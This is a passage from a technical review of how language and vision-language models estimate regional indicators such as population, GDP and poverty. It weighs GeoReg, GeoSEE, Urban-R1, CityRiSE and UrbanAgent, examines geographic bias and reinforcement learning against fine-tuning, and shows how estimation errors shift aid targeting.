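GeoReg outperformed other methods in 87.2% of comparisons, but it did best where labels are least scarce in practice. In Cambodia, the poorest of the three countries, putting the examples in the prompt gave a higher average than GeoReg (0.65 against 0.52). All three models that used only satellite images also estimated Cambodia's population better than GeoReg did.

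Most of the benefit comes from the limits on the weights. Without a language model, a regression on all the features scored an average of 0.48 across all countries and indicators. Using GPT-3.5 only to drop irrelevant features left the average at 0.48, adding the limits raised it to 0.55, and the full method reached 0.58. GPT-4o mini did as well as GPT-3.5, but Llama 70B scored only 0.49.

### Comparing regions in words

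The earlier method, GeoSEE, gives the language model a much larger role, because GPT-4 makes the estimates itself:

1. GPT-4 selects the features that would help to estimate, say, the population of Malawi's districts. Han and colleagues ask ten times and keep the features that come up at least five times.
2. A template turns each region into a paragraph. The one for Dedza gives its address, an area of 4,008 square kilometres, a total light intensity of 456, a built-up share and so on.
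3. GPT-4 estimates one region at a time, with other regions and their values in the prompt as examples.

If there are no labels, the examples in step 3 are GPT-4's own earlier estimates. The estimate for the first region is the average of three attempts, and each new estimate is added to the pool of possible examples. For every region, the method picks five examples spread evenly from the lowest to the highest estimate so far, to show the model the range of values. It also picks the five examples whose features are most similar to the region's own. If there are five true labels, every prompt includes all five, along with three evenly spread examples and three similar ones.

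The tests covered South Korea, Vietnam, Cambodia and Malawi. Without labels, GeoSEE had an average correlation of 0.53 for total population, elderly population, the share with a degree and labour force participation. Night lights alone, a far simpler method, did almost as well at 0.49, and GPT-4 with text from Wikipedia reached 0.40. Han and colleagues ignored the sign of the correlations in this test, so an estimate that ranked districts in exactly the reverse order would have scored 1.

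With five labels, and with the sign now counted, GeoSEE rose to 0.66. GPT-4 with Wikipedia text scored 0.44, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the five examples as in *GeoLLM* scored 0.31, and night lights scored 0.28.

GeoSEE's scores with five labels are higher than GeoReg's on seven of the eight combinations of country and indicator that both papers cover. Some of that advantage probably comes from recall of published statistics. GeoSEE's prompts include the address, and its correlation for the population of Vietnam's provinces was 0.998, which is hard to explain by satellite features. In Vietnam, GPT-4 did better with the addresses alone (0.79) than with the full method (0.72). GeoReg's regression receives no place names, so its scores are better evidence of how well estimation would work in places without published statistics.

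Choosing examples carefully also matters less than the average scores suggest. With five labels, random examples lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.58, but nearly all of the drop came from Cambodia, which has only 25 provinces. Random examples made no difference in Vietnam and raised the score in Malawi from 0.49 to 0.54.

### Whether the language model brings its bias along

Both methods rely most on the language model where labels are scarcest. If the model has learned little or false information about a region, its errors will affect the estimates there.

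Vision-language models favour certain answers when they have little evidence. In *SDGBiasBench*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions about development without showing them any data. The three options ran from less to more developed, so a model with no preference should have chosen each about a third of the time. LLaVA-1.5 almost always chose the most developed option for infrastructure and education, while Qwen2.5-VL chose the least developed option at least about half the time for health and infrastructure. When the models were given written data about a place, adding pictures of it changed their accuracy little and sometimes lowered it.

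Lin and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining. When a model is unsure, their method lowers the scores of answers the model would also have favoured without the pictures. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 28% to 53% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 54% to 65%. However, the method has four settings to tune on labelled data, and the default answers it corrects are tied to topics rather than regions. Wongso and colleagues did study regional bias, but in stereotypes about residents rather than in estimates of an indicator. They found that their decision models had largely inherited low ratings of people in poor regions from the underlying language models, and that further training may have added to the bias on some topics.

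The direct evidence on indicators comes from GeoSEE and GeoReg and is mixed. Given only an address and no labels, GPT-4 had an average correlation of 0.62 in South Korea and 0.26 in Malawi. Part of this gap arises because Malawi is harder to estimate. Night lights, which involve no language model, also did worse there (0.39, against 0.60 in South Korea). But the gap is wider for GPT-4, which is consistent with the model having less information about Malawi.

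Five local labels changed this considerably. GeoSEE still scored lower in Malawi than in South Korea (0.49 against 0.70), but only because of labour force participation. Its averages on the other three indicators were 0.73 in Malawi and 0.71 in South Korea. The correlation for labour force participation in Malawi was −0.26, so GeoSEE tended to put districts in the wrong order even with five correct answers in the prompt. A false prior could explain this error. GPT-4 may associate developed districts with more people in work, whereas in a farming country participation can be higher in the countryside. Han and colleagues did not investigate this.

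GeoReg allows a more direct check because its prior is a list of signs. Ahn and colleagues compared the features that GPT-3.5 had classified as positive for population with those that were actually positively correlated with it across all regions. The overlap (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.82 in South Korea, 0.46 in Vietnam and 0.52 in Cambodia. For negative features, the overlap was similar in all three countries, at 0.57 to 0.63. GPT-3.5's knowledge therefore seems less reliable in the two poorer countries, although in a country with 25 provinces, a single unusual province can change the sign of a weak correlation.

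A less reliable prior can still be worth having. These are the average correlations with and without it:

| | South Korea | Vietnam | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all features | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| With limits on the weights | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Full GeoReg | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The limits helped more in Vietnam and Cambodia than in South Korea. The prior was most accurate in South Korea, but the regression also needed it least there. The figures for Cambodia are very noisy, with standard errors of nearly 0.2, so the gain there could be due to chance. Still, there is no evidence here that the prior made estimates worse overall in the poorer countries.

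These correlations would not reveal estimates that were too low for the whole of Malawi. GeoReg has some protection against such an error because the language model determines only the signs of the weights, and the local labels set the overall level. GeoSEE without labels has no such protection, because GPT-4's guess for one district becomes an example for the next. If its first guess for a Malawian district is too low, the error can spread through the country.

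Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 five labelled regions from one country as examples for making estimates in another. This usually gave better estimates than using no labels, but examples from the three Asian countries in the test made the estimates worse for Malawi, the only African country.

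## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

With thousands of labelled regions instead of five, researchers can train a vision-language model to make the estimates itself. Most have used supervised fine-tuning, and some of the resulting models did badly in new cities and countries. Two 2025 projects, Urban-R1 and CityRiSE, used reinforcement learning instead. Both argue that fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the patterns of its training regions, while reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that works anywhere. Their models beat fine-tuned ones in most tests on unseen regions, but it is much less clear that they reduce geographic bias.

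### The argument against supervised fine-tuning

For a prompt *x* and a correct answer made up of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is lowest when the model gives a high probability to exactly the answer in the training data. Wang and colleagues, who built Urban-R1, argue that this makes a model copy whatever correlations hold in the training regions, such as the link between dense infrastructure and high income, and that these correlations fail elsewhere. In their example, a region has a house price rating of 8.5. A fine-tuned model gave it 4.8, partly because the area lacked landmarks. Urban-R1 considered the mix of land uses and the local cost of living, and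 did better.

The general argument comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on one version of a task and tested it on another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model chose compass directions in training and turns such as "left" in the test. These are the percentages of correct answers or steps under the changed rules:

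| Task | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning on one set of rules nearly destroyed the model's ability to navigate under another. But in both tasks the new rule is in the prompt, so a model can succeed by following instructions. Nobody can write a prompt describing how the look of a street relates to wealth in a country that hasn't been surveyed. If the relation is different there, a model can't learn it from rewards based on other countries.

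Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily avoid shortcuts either. Wang and colleagues write that it rewards reasoning based on observable features and penalizes spurious correlations, but their reward formula scores only the final number and the format of the answer. If dense infrastructure goes with high income in most of the training regions, a model that infers high income from dense infrastructure will earn high rewards.

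Reinforcement learning does have a more mundane advantage, which is that the reward can depend on how far the answer is from the truth. Supervised fine-tuning treats a rating as text. If the correct rating is 8.0, the loss on the first digit depends only on the probability the model gives to 8, whether its other guesses are mostly 7s or mostly 1s. A reward based on distance should improve estimates in both seen and unseen regions.

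### Group relative policy optimization

Both projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each region in the training data, it works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each with some reasoning and a rating. Because it picks tokens partly at random, the answers differ.
2. A formula gives each answer a reward.
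3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, within set limits.

In Urban-R1, the reward in step 2 is

$$R=(1-\lambda)R_{\text{acc}}+\lambda R_{\text{fmt}}$$

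The format reward *R*<sub>fmt</sub> is 1 if the answer follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets its weight. Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy reward *R*<sub>acc</sub> as the absolute error divided by a constant. Taken literally, this would reward large errors, so they presumably subtract the quotient from 1.

Suppose a region's true rating is 8.0, the accuracy reward is 1 minus a tenth of the error, and all four answers are in the right format, so we can leave out the format reward. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.224.

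| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.34 |
| 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The limits in step 4 come from a clipped objective. For each token of an answer with advantage *A*, training maximizes

$$\min\big(\sigma A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\sigma,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where σ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If ε is 0.2, there is nothing to gain from making the tokens of the answer 7.0 more than 20% likelier, or from making those of the answer 1.0 more than 20% less likely, until the model has written a new set of answers. A separate penalty keeps the model close to the original one.

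Advantages are relative, so training makes the answer 5.0 more likely even though it is 3 points too low, because the average answer was worse. Rewards of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84 would produce the same four advantages, so a region that the model already estimates well can affect training as much as one it gets badly wrong.

If all four answers are 3.0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about accuracy from the region. Fine-tuning would have pushed it towards 8.0. GRPO therefore provides little training signal for directional errors, where a model is consistently wrong in the same way. In practice the answers usually vary somewhat, so GRPO can still correct these errors, but only if the model sometimes guesses higher.

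Wang and colleagues describe the method as comparing answers within a "geographic group", which is a set of answers for one region. No term in the objective compares regions, so the method does not balance one part of the world against another. Unlike worst-group training, GRPO gives no extra weight to the group with the largest error, so if 4% of the training regions are African, they have roughly 4% of the influence on training.

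### Urban-R1 in unseen regions

Urban-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Its prompts ask it to reason from both the satellite image and the location details, and then to rate one of five indicators from 0.0 to 9.9. Wang and colleagues trained it on 6,000 examples in total, with four graphics processors. These are the ρ values in unseen regions:

| Indicator | Urban-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | InternVL2.5-4B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, zero-shot |
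|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.833 | 0.738 | 0.028 | 0.734 |
| Population | 0.907 | 0.840 | 0.382 | 0.899 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.839 | 0.691 | 0.448 | 0.728 |
| Poverty | 0.915 | 0.808 | 0.489 | 0.630 |
| House price | 0.765 | 0.363 | 0.317 | −0.009 |

Urban-R1 performed best on every indicator, though its lead over GPT-4o on population was negligible. The comparison with the fine-tuned Qwen is the most informative because both started from the same model and were trained on the same regions.

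On average, Urban-R1's ρ was 0.16 higher than the fine-tuned Qwen's in both seen and unseen regions. If fine-tuning memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes, the gap should have been much smaller in the regions the fine-tuned model had learned from. The equal gaps fit better with a simpler explanation, that this round of reinforcement learning produced a better estimator everywhere.

The fine-tuned Qwen may also have been a weak baseline. In seen regions, it had a lower ρ on all five indicators than the fine-tuned InternVL, a smaller model that the researchers trained with different software. A better-tuned version might have narrowed Urban-R1's lead.

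Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning damaged the model's other abilities. The fine-tuned Qwen did worse than the original at classifying land use in satellite images, a task neither model had trained for. Urban-R1 came first on two of five such tasks: matching a satellite image to one of four locations, and choosing the satellite image with the most food outlets.

### Removing the image or the text

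Wang and colleagues also tested Urban-R1 without the satellite image and without the coordinates, address and place names. These are the R² values in seen regions:

| Indicator | Image and text | Image only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.836 | 0.824 | 0.338 |
| Population | 0.775 | 0.767 | 0.577 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.785 | 0.712 | 0.241 |
| Poverty | 0.777 | 0.741 | 0.461 |
| House price | 0.723 | −0.691 | −0.311 |

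The text made almost no difference for GDP, population and poverty, so Urban-R1's estimates of these indicators depend mainly on what a place looks like from above. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning taught the model not to rely on surface cues, because a model that estimates GDP from a satellite image alone is probably relying heavily on how built-up the area is.

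For house prices, by contrast, Urban-R1 needed both inputs. But a model trained on text alone should at least learn to predict the average price, which would give an R² of about 0. The scores of −0.311 and −0.691 therefore suggest that the researchers trained the model on both inputs and removed one or the other only at test time. In that case, the table shows how much Urban-R1 depends on each input, not how well a model could do if trained without it.

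The test covers only seen regions. Place names could matter more, or less, where the model has had no training examples nearby.

### How much each model lost in unseen regions

Urban-R1's high scores in unseen regions don't show that it has a smaller accuracy gap. This table compares the two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by how much ρ changed between seen and unseen regions:

| Indicator | Urban-R1, seen → unseen | Change | Fine-tuned Qwen, change |
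|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.897 → 0.833 | −0.064 | −0.047 |
| Population | 0.886 → 0.907 | +0.021 | +0.035 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.880 → 0.839 | −0.041 | −0.023 |
| Poverty | 0.911 → 0.915 | +0.004 | +0.036 |
| House price | 0.832 → 0.765 | −0.067 | −0.164 |

The fine-tuned model's performance dropped slightly less than Urban-R1's on four of the five indicators, but these differences are too small to mean much. The difference was larger on house price, where Urban-R1's performance dropped by 0.10 less. That difference is also uncertain, because with 226 unseen test cases, I estimate a margin of error of roughly ±0.15.

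The score itself matters as well as how far it falls. For ranking unsurveyed regions by poverty, a ρ of 0.915 is better than one of 0.808, whatever each model scored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues count a higher ρ as less bias, so Urban-R1 is less biased by their definition. But although the results show higher accuracy, they don't show a narrower gap between regions.

The Urban-R1 paper also gives little evidence on directional error, meaning whether a model ranks some regions too high and others too low. Its map of poverty ranks in unseen regions shows Urban-R1 matching the true pattern better than a fine-tuned model does, but it has no table of scores by continent or income group. The paper reports that GPT-4o ranks Africa's GDP too low and Europe's too high, but gives no figure for how much of that error remains in Urban-R1.

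The house price result, the most favourable to Urban-R1, comes from only New York, Melbourne and Singapore. Either the unseen regions include other parts of cities in the training data, or the model trained on only one or two cities. GPT-4o's ρ of about zero also needs explaining, since language models have done well on American home values. The ratings may depend on how the researchers combined the three housing markets, which a model can learn from training examples but not zero-shot.

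### CityRiSE's rewards and extra tasks

CityRiSE also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it rates regions from 1 to 10 and uses street and satellite images from CityLens. Liu and colleagues trained it on five indicators: GDP, population, mental health, public transport use and the share of residents with a bachelor's degree.

Their accuracy reward depends on the error *e* through the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones:

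$$R=\exp(-\alpha L(e)),\qquad L(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & |e|\le\delta\\ \delta\left(|e|-\tfrac12\delta\right) & |e|>\delta\end{cases}$$

If α and δ are both 1, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.61 for an error of one point, 0.22 for an error of two points and almost 0 for an error of seven points.

A keyword reward gives the model credit for mentioning people, vehicles, greenery, road infrastructure, street furniture and buildings in its reasoning. It gives extra credit for the word "location", to encourage the model to identify the city and use what it has learned about it. This could improve estimates, but it could also lead the model to apply a city's reputation to all of its neighbourhoods. The reward checks only for the words, so a model can earn it without examining the features it mentions.

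The keywords seem to help. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with general words for deliberation, such as "Hmm" and "Therefore", results were worse on all six tasks they compared. R² for violent crime fell from 0.30 to −0.14 without any keyword reward, and R² for population in unseen cities fell from 0.36 to 0.04 without the Huber-based reward.

Only 2,828 of the 5,109 training samples ask for an indicator. The rest are extra tasks meant to build more general skills:

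| Task | Samples |
|---|---|
| Pick which of three street images comes from furthest away | 632 |
| Name the city in a street image | 350 |
| Decide which of two street images shows the place with the higher indicator | 699 |
| Count objects | 300 |
| Complete a visual pattern | 300 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that these tasks are important for transfer. For example, R² for mental health in unseen cities fell from 0.26 to −0.71 without the counting and pattern tasks. But in the full results first released in 2025, removing all the extra tasks lowered the overall R² only from 0.361 to 0.356, while removing just the street-image tasks lowered it to 0.034. Differences between individual training runs are a likely reason why removing some of the tasks did more harm than removing all of them. If so, the mental health result may also be partly noise.

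### CityRiSE in new cities

These are CityRiSE's R² values, next to those of the best other model in the unseen cities:

| Indicator | CityRiSE, seen → unseen cities | Best other model, unseen cities |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.385 → 0.391 | 0.444 (GPT-4.1 mini) |
| Population | 0.334 → 0.365 | 0.274 (UrbanMLLM) |
| Mental health | 0.399 → 0.259 | 0.329 (UrbanMLLM) |
| Public transport use | 0.594 → −0.635 | 0.413 (GPT-4.1 mini) |
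| Bachelor's degrees | 0.603 → 0.286 | 0.063 (UI-CoT) |

UrbanMLLM, a fine-tuned version of the same base model, did far better than CityRiSE on GDP and population in the seen cities (0.691 and 0.574) but worse in the unseen ones. This looks much more like the pattern the theory predicts.

The population estimates provide the best evidence. After again using the random guesses to correct for how much the true values vary, we find that UrbanMLLM's squared errors more than doubled in the new cities, while CityRiSE's grew by about a third.

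The GDP result is less impressive than it looks. By the same rough calculation, CityRiSE's squared errors were about half as large in the unseen cities as in the seen ones, but those of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B also fell by more than half. The unseen cities probably happen to suit Qwen's guesses about GDP. GPT-4.1 mini, which had no training on the task, scored 0.05 higher than CityRiSE in the unseen cities, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

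On public transport use, CityRiSE did worse than the model it was built from, which had an R² of −0.118. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the test images show no clear signs of public transport, and that fewer people use it in the test cities than in the training cities. The second explanation implies a directional error, because a model trained on cities where more people use public transport will tend to overestimate its use elsewhere. Reinforcement learning didn't prevent this. CityLens has commuting data only for American cities, so the failure occurred within a single country. The study reports only R², not ρ, which would show whether CityRiSE still ranked the regions sensibly.

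Scores in new cities also depend heavily on the test data. In the 2025 results, CityRiSE had an R² of −0.255 on GDP in unseen cities and −4.387 on public transport. Random guesses also scored differently in the 2025 results than in the version published in 2026, so the test data or their scaling must have changed before publication. CityRiSE scored higher than GPT-4.1 mini on GDP in the 2025 results but lower in the published version.

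### Indicators the model never trained on

Liu and colleagues also asked for estimates of five indicators absent from training. Most of these tests use the training cities, but the life expectancy test also uses new cities.

| Indicator | CityRiSE | GPT-4.1 mini | UrbanMLLM | UI-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who drive to work | 0.289 | 0.252 | −2.249 | −0.939 |
| Building height | 0.366 | 0.285 | 0.314 | 0.398 |
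| Violent crime | 0.305 | −0.908 | −0.087 | 0.103 |
| Life expectancy | 0.200 | −0.023 | −1.400 | −0.493 |
| House price | 0.218 | 0.111 | −0.209 | −0.105 |

CityRiSE is the only model in the study with a positive score on all five indicators. The fine-tuned models did far worse than guessing the average on driving and life expectancy, which is stronger evidence of overfitting than the Urban-R1 results provide. However, this is overfitting to indicators rather than to places, and a model can transfer well from population to house prices within San Francisco without transferring from San Francisco to Nairobi.

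### Where the advantage comes from

CityRiSE differs from the fine-tuned models in its rewards, its extra tasks and its written reasoning, and any of these could explain why it transfers better. Liu and colleagues tested some of them separately. Adding the extra tasks to supervised fine-tuning slightly improved results in the seen cities but worsened most other results, so the tasks alone do not explain the better transfer. A version of CityRiSE trained with the same accuracy reward but answering without reasoning did better than the original Qwen and worse than the full model. Both the rewards and the reasoning therefore seem to contribute.

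The order of training may also matter. UI-CoT first learned to imitate written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved its scores in the cities it had seen in training, but did little for new cities or indicators. Liu and colleagues think its reasoning had become too rigid. But Chu and colleagues found that their model needed some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to make the format of its answers stable. Both could be right if a little fine-tuning teaches a model the format but a lot makes its reasoning rigid.

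Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer a rival explanation, in which the examples matter more than the rewards. When a model's answers to an example are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, so GRPO in effect skips examples the model almost always gets right or wrong. To imitate this, they had Qwen2.5-VL models answer each training example eight times and sorted the examples by how often the answers were correct. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model only on examples it always got wrong lowered its accuracy on artistic pictures of familiar objects from 57.3% to 43.3%, while fine-tuning on examples it sometimes got right raised it to 58.7%. After they removed the hard examples, supervised fine-tuning transferred better than reinforcement learning and took less compute.

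Nobody has tried this on GDP or poverty, and the explanation may apply less well there. In Lu and colleagues' tests an answer is either right or wrong, whereas Urban-R1's reward changes with every tenth of a point, so answers in a group rarely get identical rewards unless they are identical. If the effect does carry over, it could leave geographic bias in place, because the examples that a model always gets wrong may be concentrated in the regions it knows least about. A method that skips those examples would transfer better on average but teach the model little about those regions.

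Higher scores after reinforcement learning also don't prove that a model has learned to interpret images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models without images and then tested them with images. The models still made about half of the usual improvement at 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion. Urban-R1 and CityRiSE do use their images, since both lose accuracy without them. CityRiSE's R² on house prices fell from 0.218 to −0.277 when street images were removed at test time, but only to 0.154 when the satellite image was removed. These losses don't show how much of the improvement from training came from better use of the images.

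### A successor that searches the web

Neither the Urban-R1 project nor the CityRiSE project tested the other's model. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reasoning with Tool-Augmented Evidence for Urban Region Profiling*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) present UrbanAgent, a successor to Urban-R1 that shares two of its authors, but they don't compare it with either model. They cite both projects among methods that "still suffer from spurious causal reasoning", the fault that reinforcement learning was supposed to fix.

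UrbanAgent uses four copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, one each for satellite images, text descriptions, lists of local businesses and amenities, and the shapes and heights of buildings. They learn by supervised fine-tuning on 900 worked examples and then by GRPO on 3,000 more. They can search the web, look up night-time brightness and, for satellite images, zoom in or retrieve older ones. Another network combines their estimates, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

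The unseen test covers 200 places in Japan, Norway, Madagascar and Mexico, in cities that were absent from training. UrbanCLIP, the older contrastive model, is included for comparison. The figures are R² values, with seen places first:

| Indicator | UrbanAgent | UrbanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.626 → 0.598 | 0.532 → 0.522 |
| Population | 0.649 → 0.621 | 0.445 → 0.382 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.638 → 0.608 | 0.544 → 0.421 |

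UrbanAgent's accuracy fell by only about 0.03 on each indicator. Most of its advantage comes from combining the estimates of its four copies, not from reinforcement learning. In the unseen cities, the copies had an average R² of 0.24 before training and 0.31 after training with tools, and combining their estimates raised it to 0.61. The training helped most with the building data, where the average R² over the three indicators rose from 0.20 to 0.33. The largest gain on a single indicator was for GDP from text, which rose from 0.247 to 0.416, possibly because a web search can find facts about the local economy. With satellite images, R² for GDP fell slightly, from 0.262 to 0.237.

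With web search, the model might simply look up the answers. Hao and colleagues reply that the true values are for single square kilometres, which ordinary web pages don't report, and that the model has to give a relative rating, not the original figure. That makes copying unlikely. But a search can still reveal how rich a city is, more easily for a city in Japan than for one in Madagascar. The published scores pool all four countries, so the model could have done well in Japan and Norway and badly in Madagascar without the scores showing it.

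## Effects of regional errors on aid targeting

An agency that targets aid by area usually ranks places from poorest to richest, sets a cut-off based on its budget, and helps the places on the poorer side. An error in an estimate then changes which places get aid only if it moves a place across the cut-off.

*Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data Is Scarce* (Okamura, Ohlenburg and Tesliuc, 2024), written for the World Bank, describes how Togo used this method for its emergency cash transfers in the pandemic. Academics trained a model on data from 6,172 surveyed households to predict consumption from satellite images, road density, phone masts and other map data. They estimated consumption for every small grid cell in the country and averaged the cells in each canton, weighting them by population. The government then offered transfers in the 200 cantons estimated to be poorest, out of nearly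 400. A canton could miss out because the model overestimated its consumption, or because the population map gave too much weight to its richer parts.

### One error at a fixed budget

Suppose regions A and B have four districts each, and there is enough aid money for four of the eight. A model estimates wealth perfectly in B but underestimates it by 2 points in every district of A.

| Region | True wealth | Estimate | Among the four poorest | Gets aid |
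|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| A | 6 | 4 | No | Yes |
| B | 7 | 7 | No | No |
| A | 8 | 6 | No | No |
| B | 9 | 9 | No | No |

Each region should get two places, but region A gets three and region B gets one. The pooled ρ is still 0.93, and the ranking within each region is entirely correct.

The same error can do more harm or none, depending on the budget. The model's estimates lead to the right choice if there is money for three districts, but if there is only enough for two, both places go to A.

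If a donor chose the poorest regions using GPT-4o's estimates of GDP, which rank Africa too low, the error would favour Africa by making it look poorer than it is. But in a programme that distributes vaccines by headcount, a region whose population was underestimated would receive too few doses.

An error that affects a whole country equally does not change how a government ranks its own districts, but it can distort a donor's comparison of several countries. If the government instead gives aid to every district below a fixed poverty line, the same error can change how many qualify. For example, if the line were at 5.5 and the model's estimates for both regions were 2 points too low, six districts would qualify instead of four.

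### Simulated aid programmes in ten countries

Emily Aiken, Esther Rolf and Joshua Blumenstock measured these effects with survey data in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*. They used the DHS wealth index for Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines. They built a similar index of household assets for Mexico, and used consumption estimates for India and household income for the United States.

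In each country, a ridge regression on features of satellite images was fitted to three quarters of the places and tested on the rest, over 100 random splits. Because each regression was trained and tested in the same country, the results apply only to filling gaps in the data for a country that has already been surveyed.

Across whole countries, ρ was between 0.71 and 0.83, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places. In every country, ρ was well below the national figure for urban places, rural places or both. In Indonesia, a prediction of whether a place was urban ranked places by wealth almost as well (0.71) as the wealth estimates did (0.78). The wealth estimates were much better than the urban prediction in India (0.74 against 0.26) and the United States (0.71 against 0.24), so the images also contain other information about wealth.

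The researchers then simulated programmes meant to aid the poorest fifth of places. Nationwide programmes reached 54 to 71% of the places that should have received aid, depending on the country. Programmes limited to rural areas reached 38 to 73%, and those limited to urban areas 46 to 65%. Because each programme aided a fixed number of places, every place it wrongly missed was replaced by one that should not have received aid.

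Some of these mistakes favoured towns over the countryside or the reverse. This is the share of the selected places that were rural:

| Country | Using true wealth (%) | Using satellite estimates (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4 | 92.4 | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9 | 84.7 | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7 | 96.3 | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 90.9 | 87.6 | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1 | 90.7 | −2.4 |
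| Mexico | 90.2 | 88.5 | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8 | 96.5 | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0 | 99.3 | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0 | 52.1 | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 90.3 | 93.6 | +3.3 |

In the first eight countries, the estimates were too close to the average, so rural places looked richer than they were and lost aid. In the other two, the estimates seem to have missed some of the urban poor.

In every country, at least 29% of places went to the wrong areas, but the split between urban and rural areas shifted by at most 5 percentage points. Most of the misdirected aid therefore came from poor accuracy within each group. A small shift can still be a large loss for a minority. Urban areas in the Philippines should have received 9.7% of the places but received 6.4%, so they lost a third of their aid.

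The average ranking error also did not reliably predict which areas would lose aid. It was in the expected direction in most countries, with rural areas ranked too high in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru and too low in the Philippines and the United States. But rural Nigeria received less aid even though the model ranked it too low, which should have brought it more. The likely reason is that the average includes many places far from the cut-off, where errors do not change who receives aid.

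### Separate averages and separate cut-offs

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock tried two corrections. The first, mean calibration, adds one constant to all urban estimates and another to all rural ones, so that each group's average matches its true average in the training data. This often brought the allocation closer to the correct one and raised R² and ρ by up to 0.02. But it widens the gap between urban and rural estimates, which shifts aid toward rural areas everywhere. That can worsen the error in the Philippines and the United States, and in Mexico, rural areas went from receiving too little aid to receiving too much.

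The second correction sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas, so that each receives the share of aid it would have received in the training data. The resulting urban–rural balance was statistically indistinguishable from the correct one in all ten countries. This is partly because the data were split at random, which makes the training and test places alike. In a country without a survey, nobody would know the correct shares.

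Both corrections also require a reliable record of which places are urban. When the researchers used satellite predictions of urban status instead, neither correction helped in most countries.

Separate cut-offs also do not improve the choice of places within a group. In the example above, reserving aid for two districts in each region would correct all the errors, but only because the model ranks the districts within each region perfectly.

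### What carries over to language models

A given error affects rankings and cut-offs in the same way whichever model produces it. Poor accuracy within cities is probably common across models too, since GPT-5.4 barely distinguished neighbouring census areas and Urban-R1's GDP estimates depend mainly on the satellite image.

The size and direction of the errors do not carry over to zero-shot language models. The regressions in the ten countries were trained on hundreds or thousands of local survey results, which set the overall level of the estimates, whereas a zero-shot model has no local results to learn from. Its input also includes place names, so its errors may depend on a province's reputation as well as its appearance. Nobody seems to have repeated the simulated programmes with a language model or a vision-language model, although the DHS data used to test *GeoLLM* would be enough to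 do so.

### Sri Lanka's provinces

Algama and colleagues evaluated their Sri Lankan poverty map by the decisions it would lead to. Their main measure is the share of the *k* poorest places that a programme with room for *k* places would reach:

$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{|\text{selected places}\cap\text{the }k\text{ truly poorest}|}{k}$$

When aid could cover only a quarter of the country's smallest divisions, the model picked 83% of the divisions that should have received it. Picking the divisions that were darkest at night found 45%, and picking at random would find 25%.

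Recall varied widely between provinces, which the national figure does not show. In the test that held out one province at a time, recall was 94% in Western Province, the richest part of the country, which includes the capital region. It was 81% in Southern Province, 59% in North Central, 58% in Uva and 46% in Northern Province, which the civil war hit hard. The model was therefore least useful in one of the provinces where an agency would especially want to use it. Algama and colleagues mention infrastructure, livelihoods, conflict and phone coverage as possible causes but did not test them.

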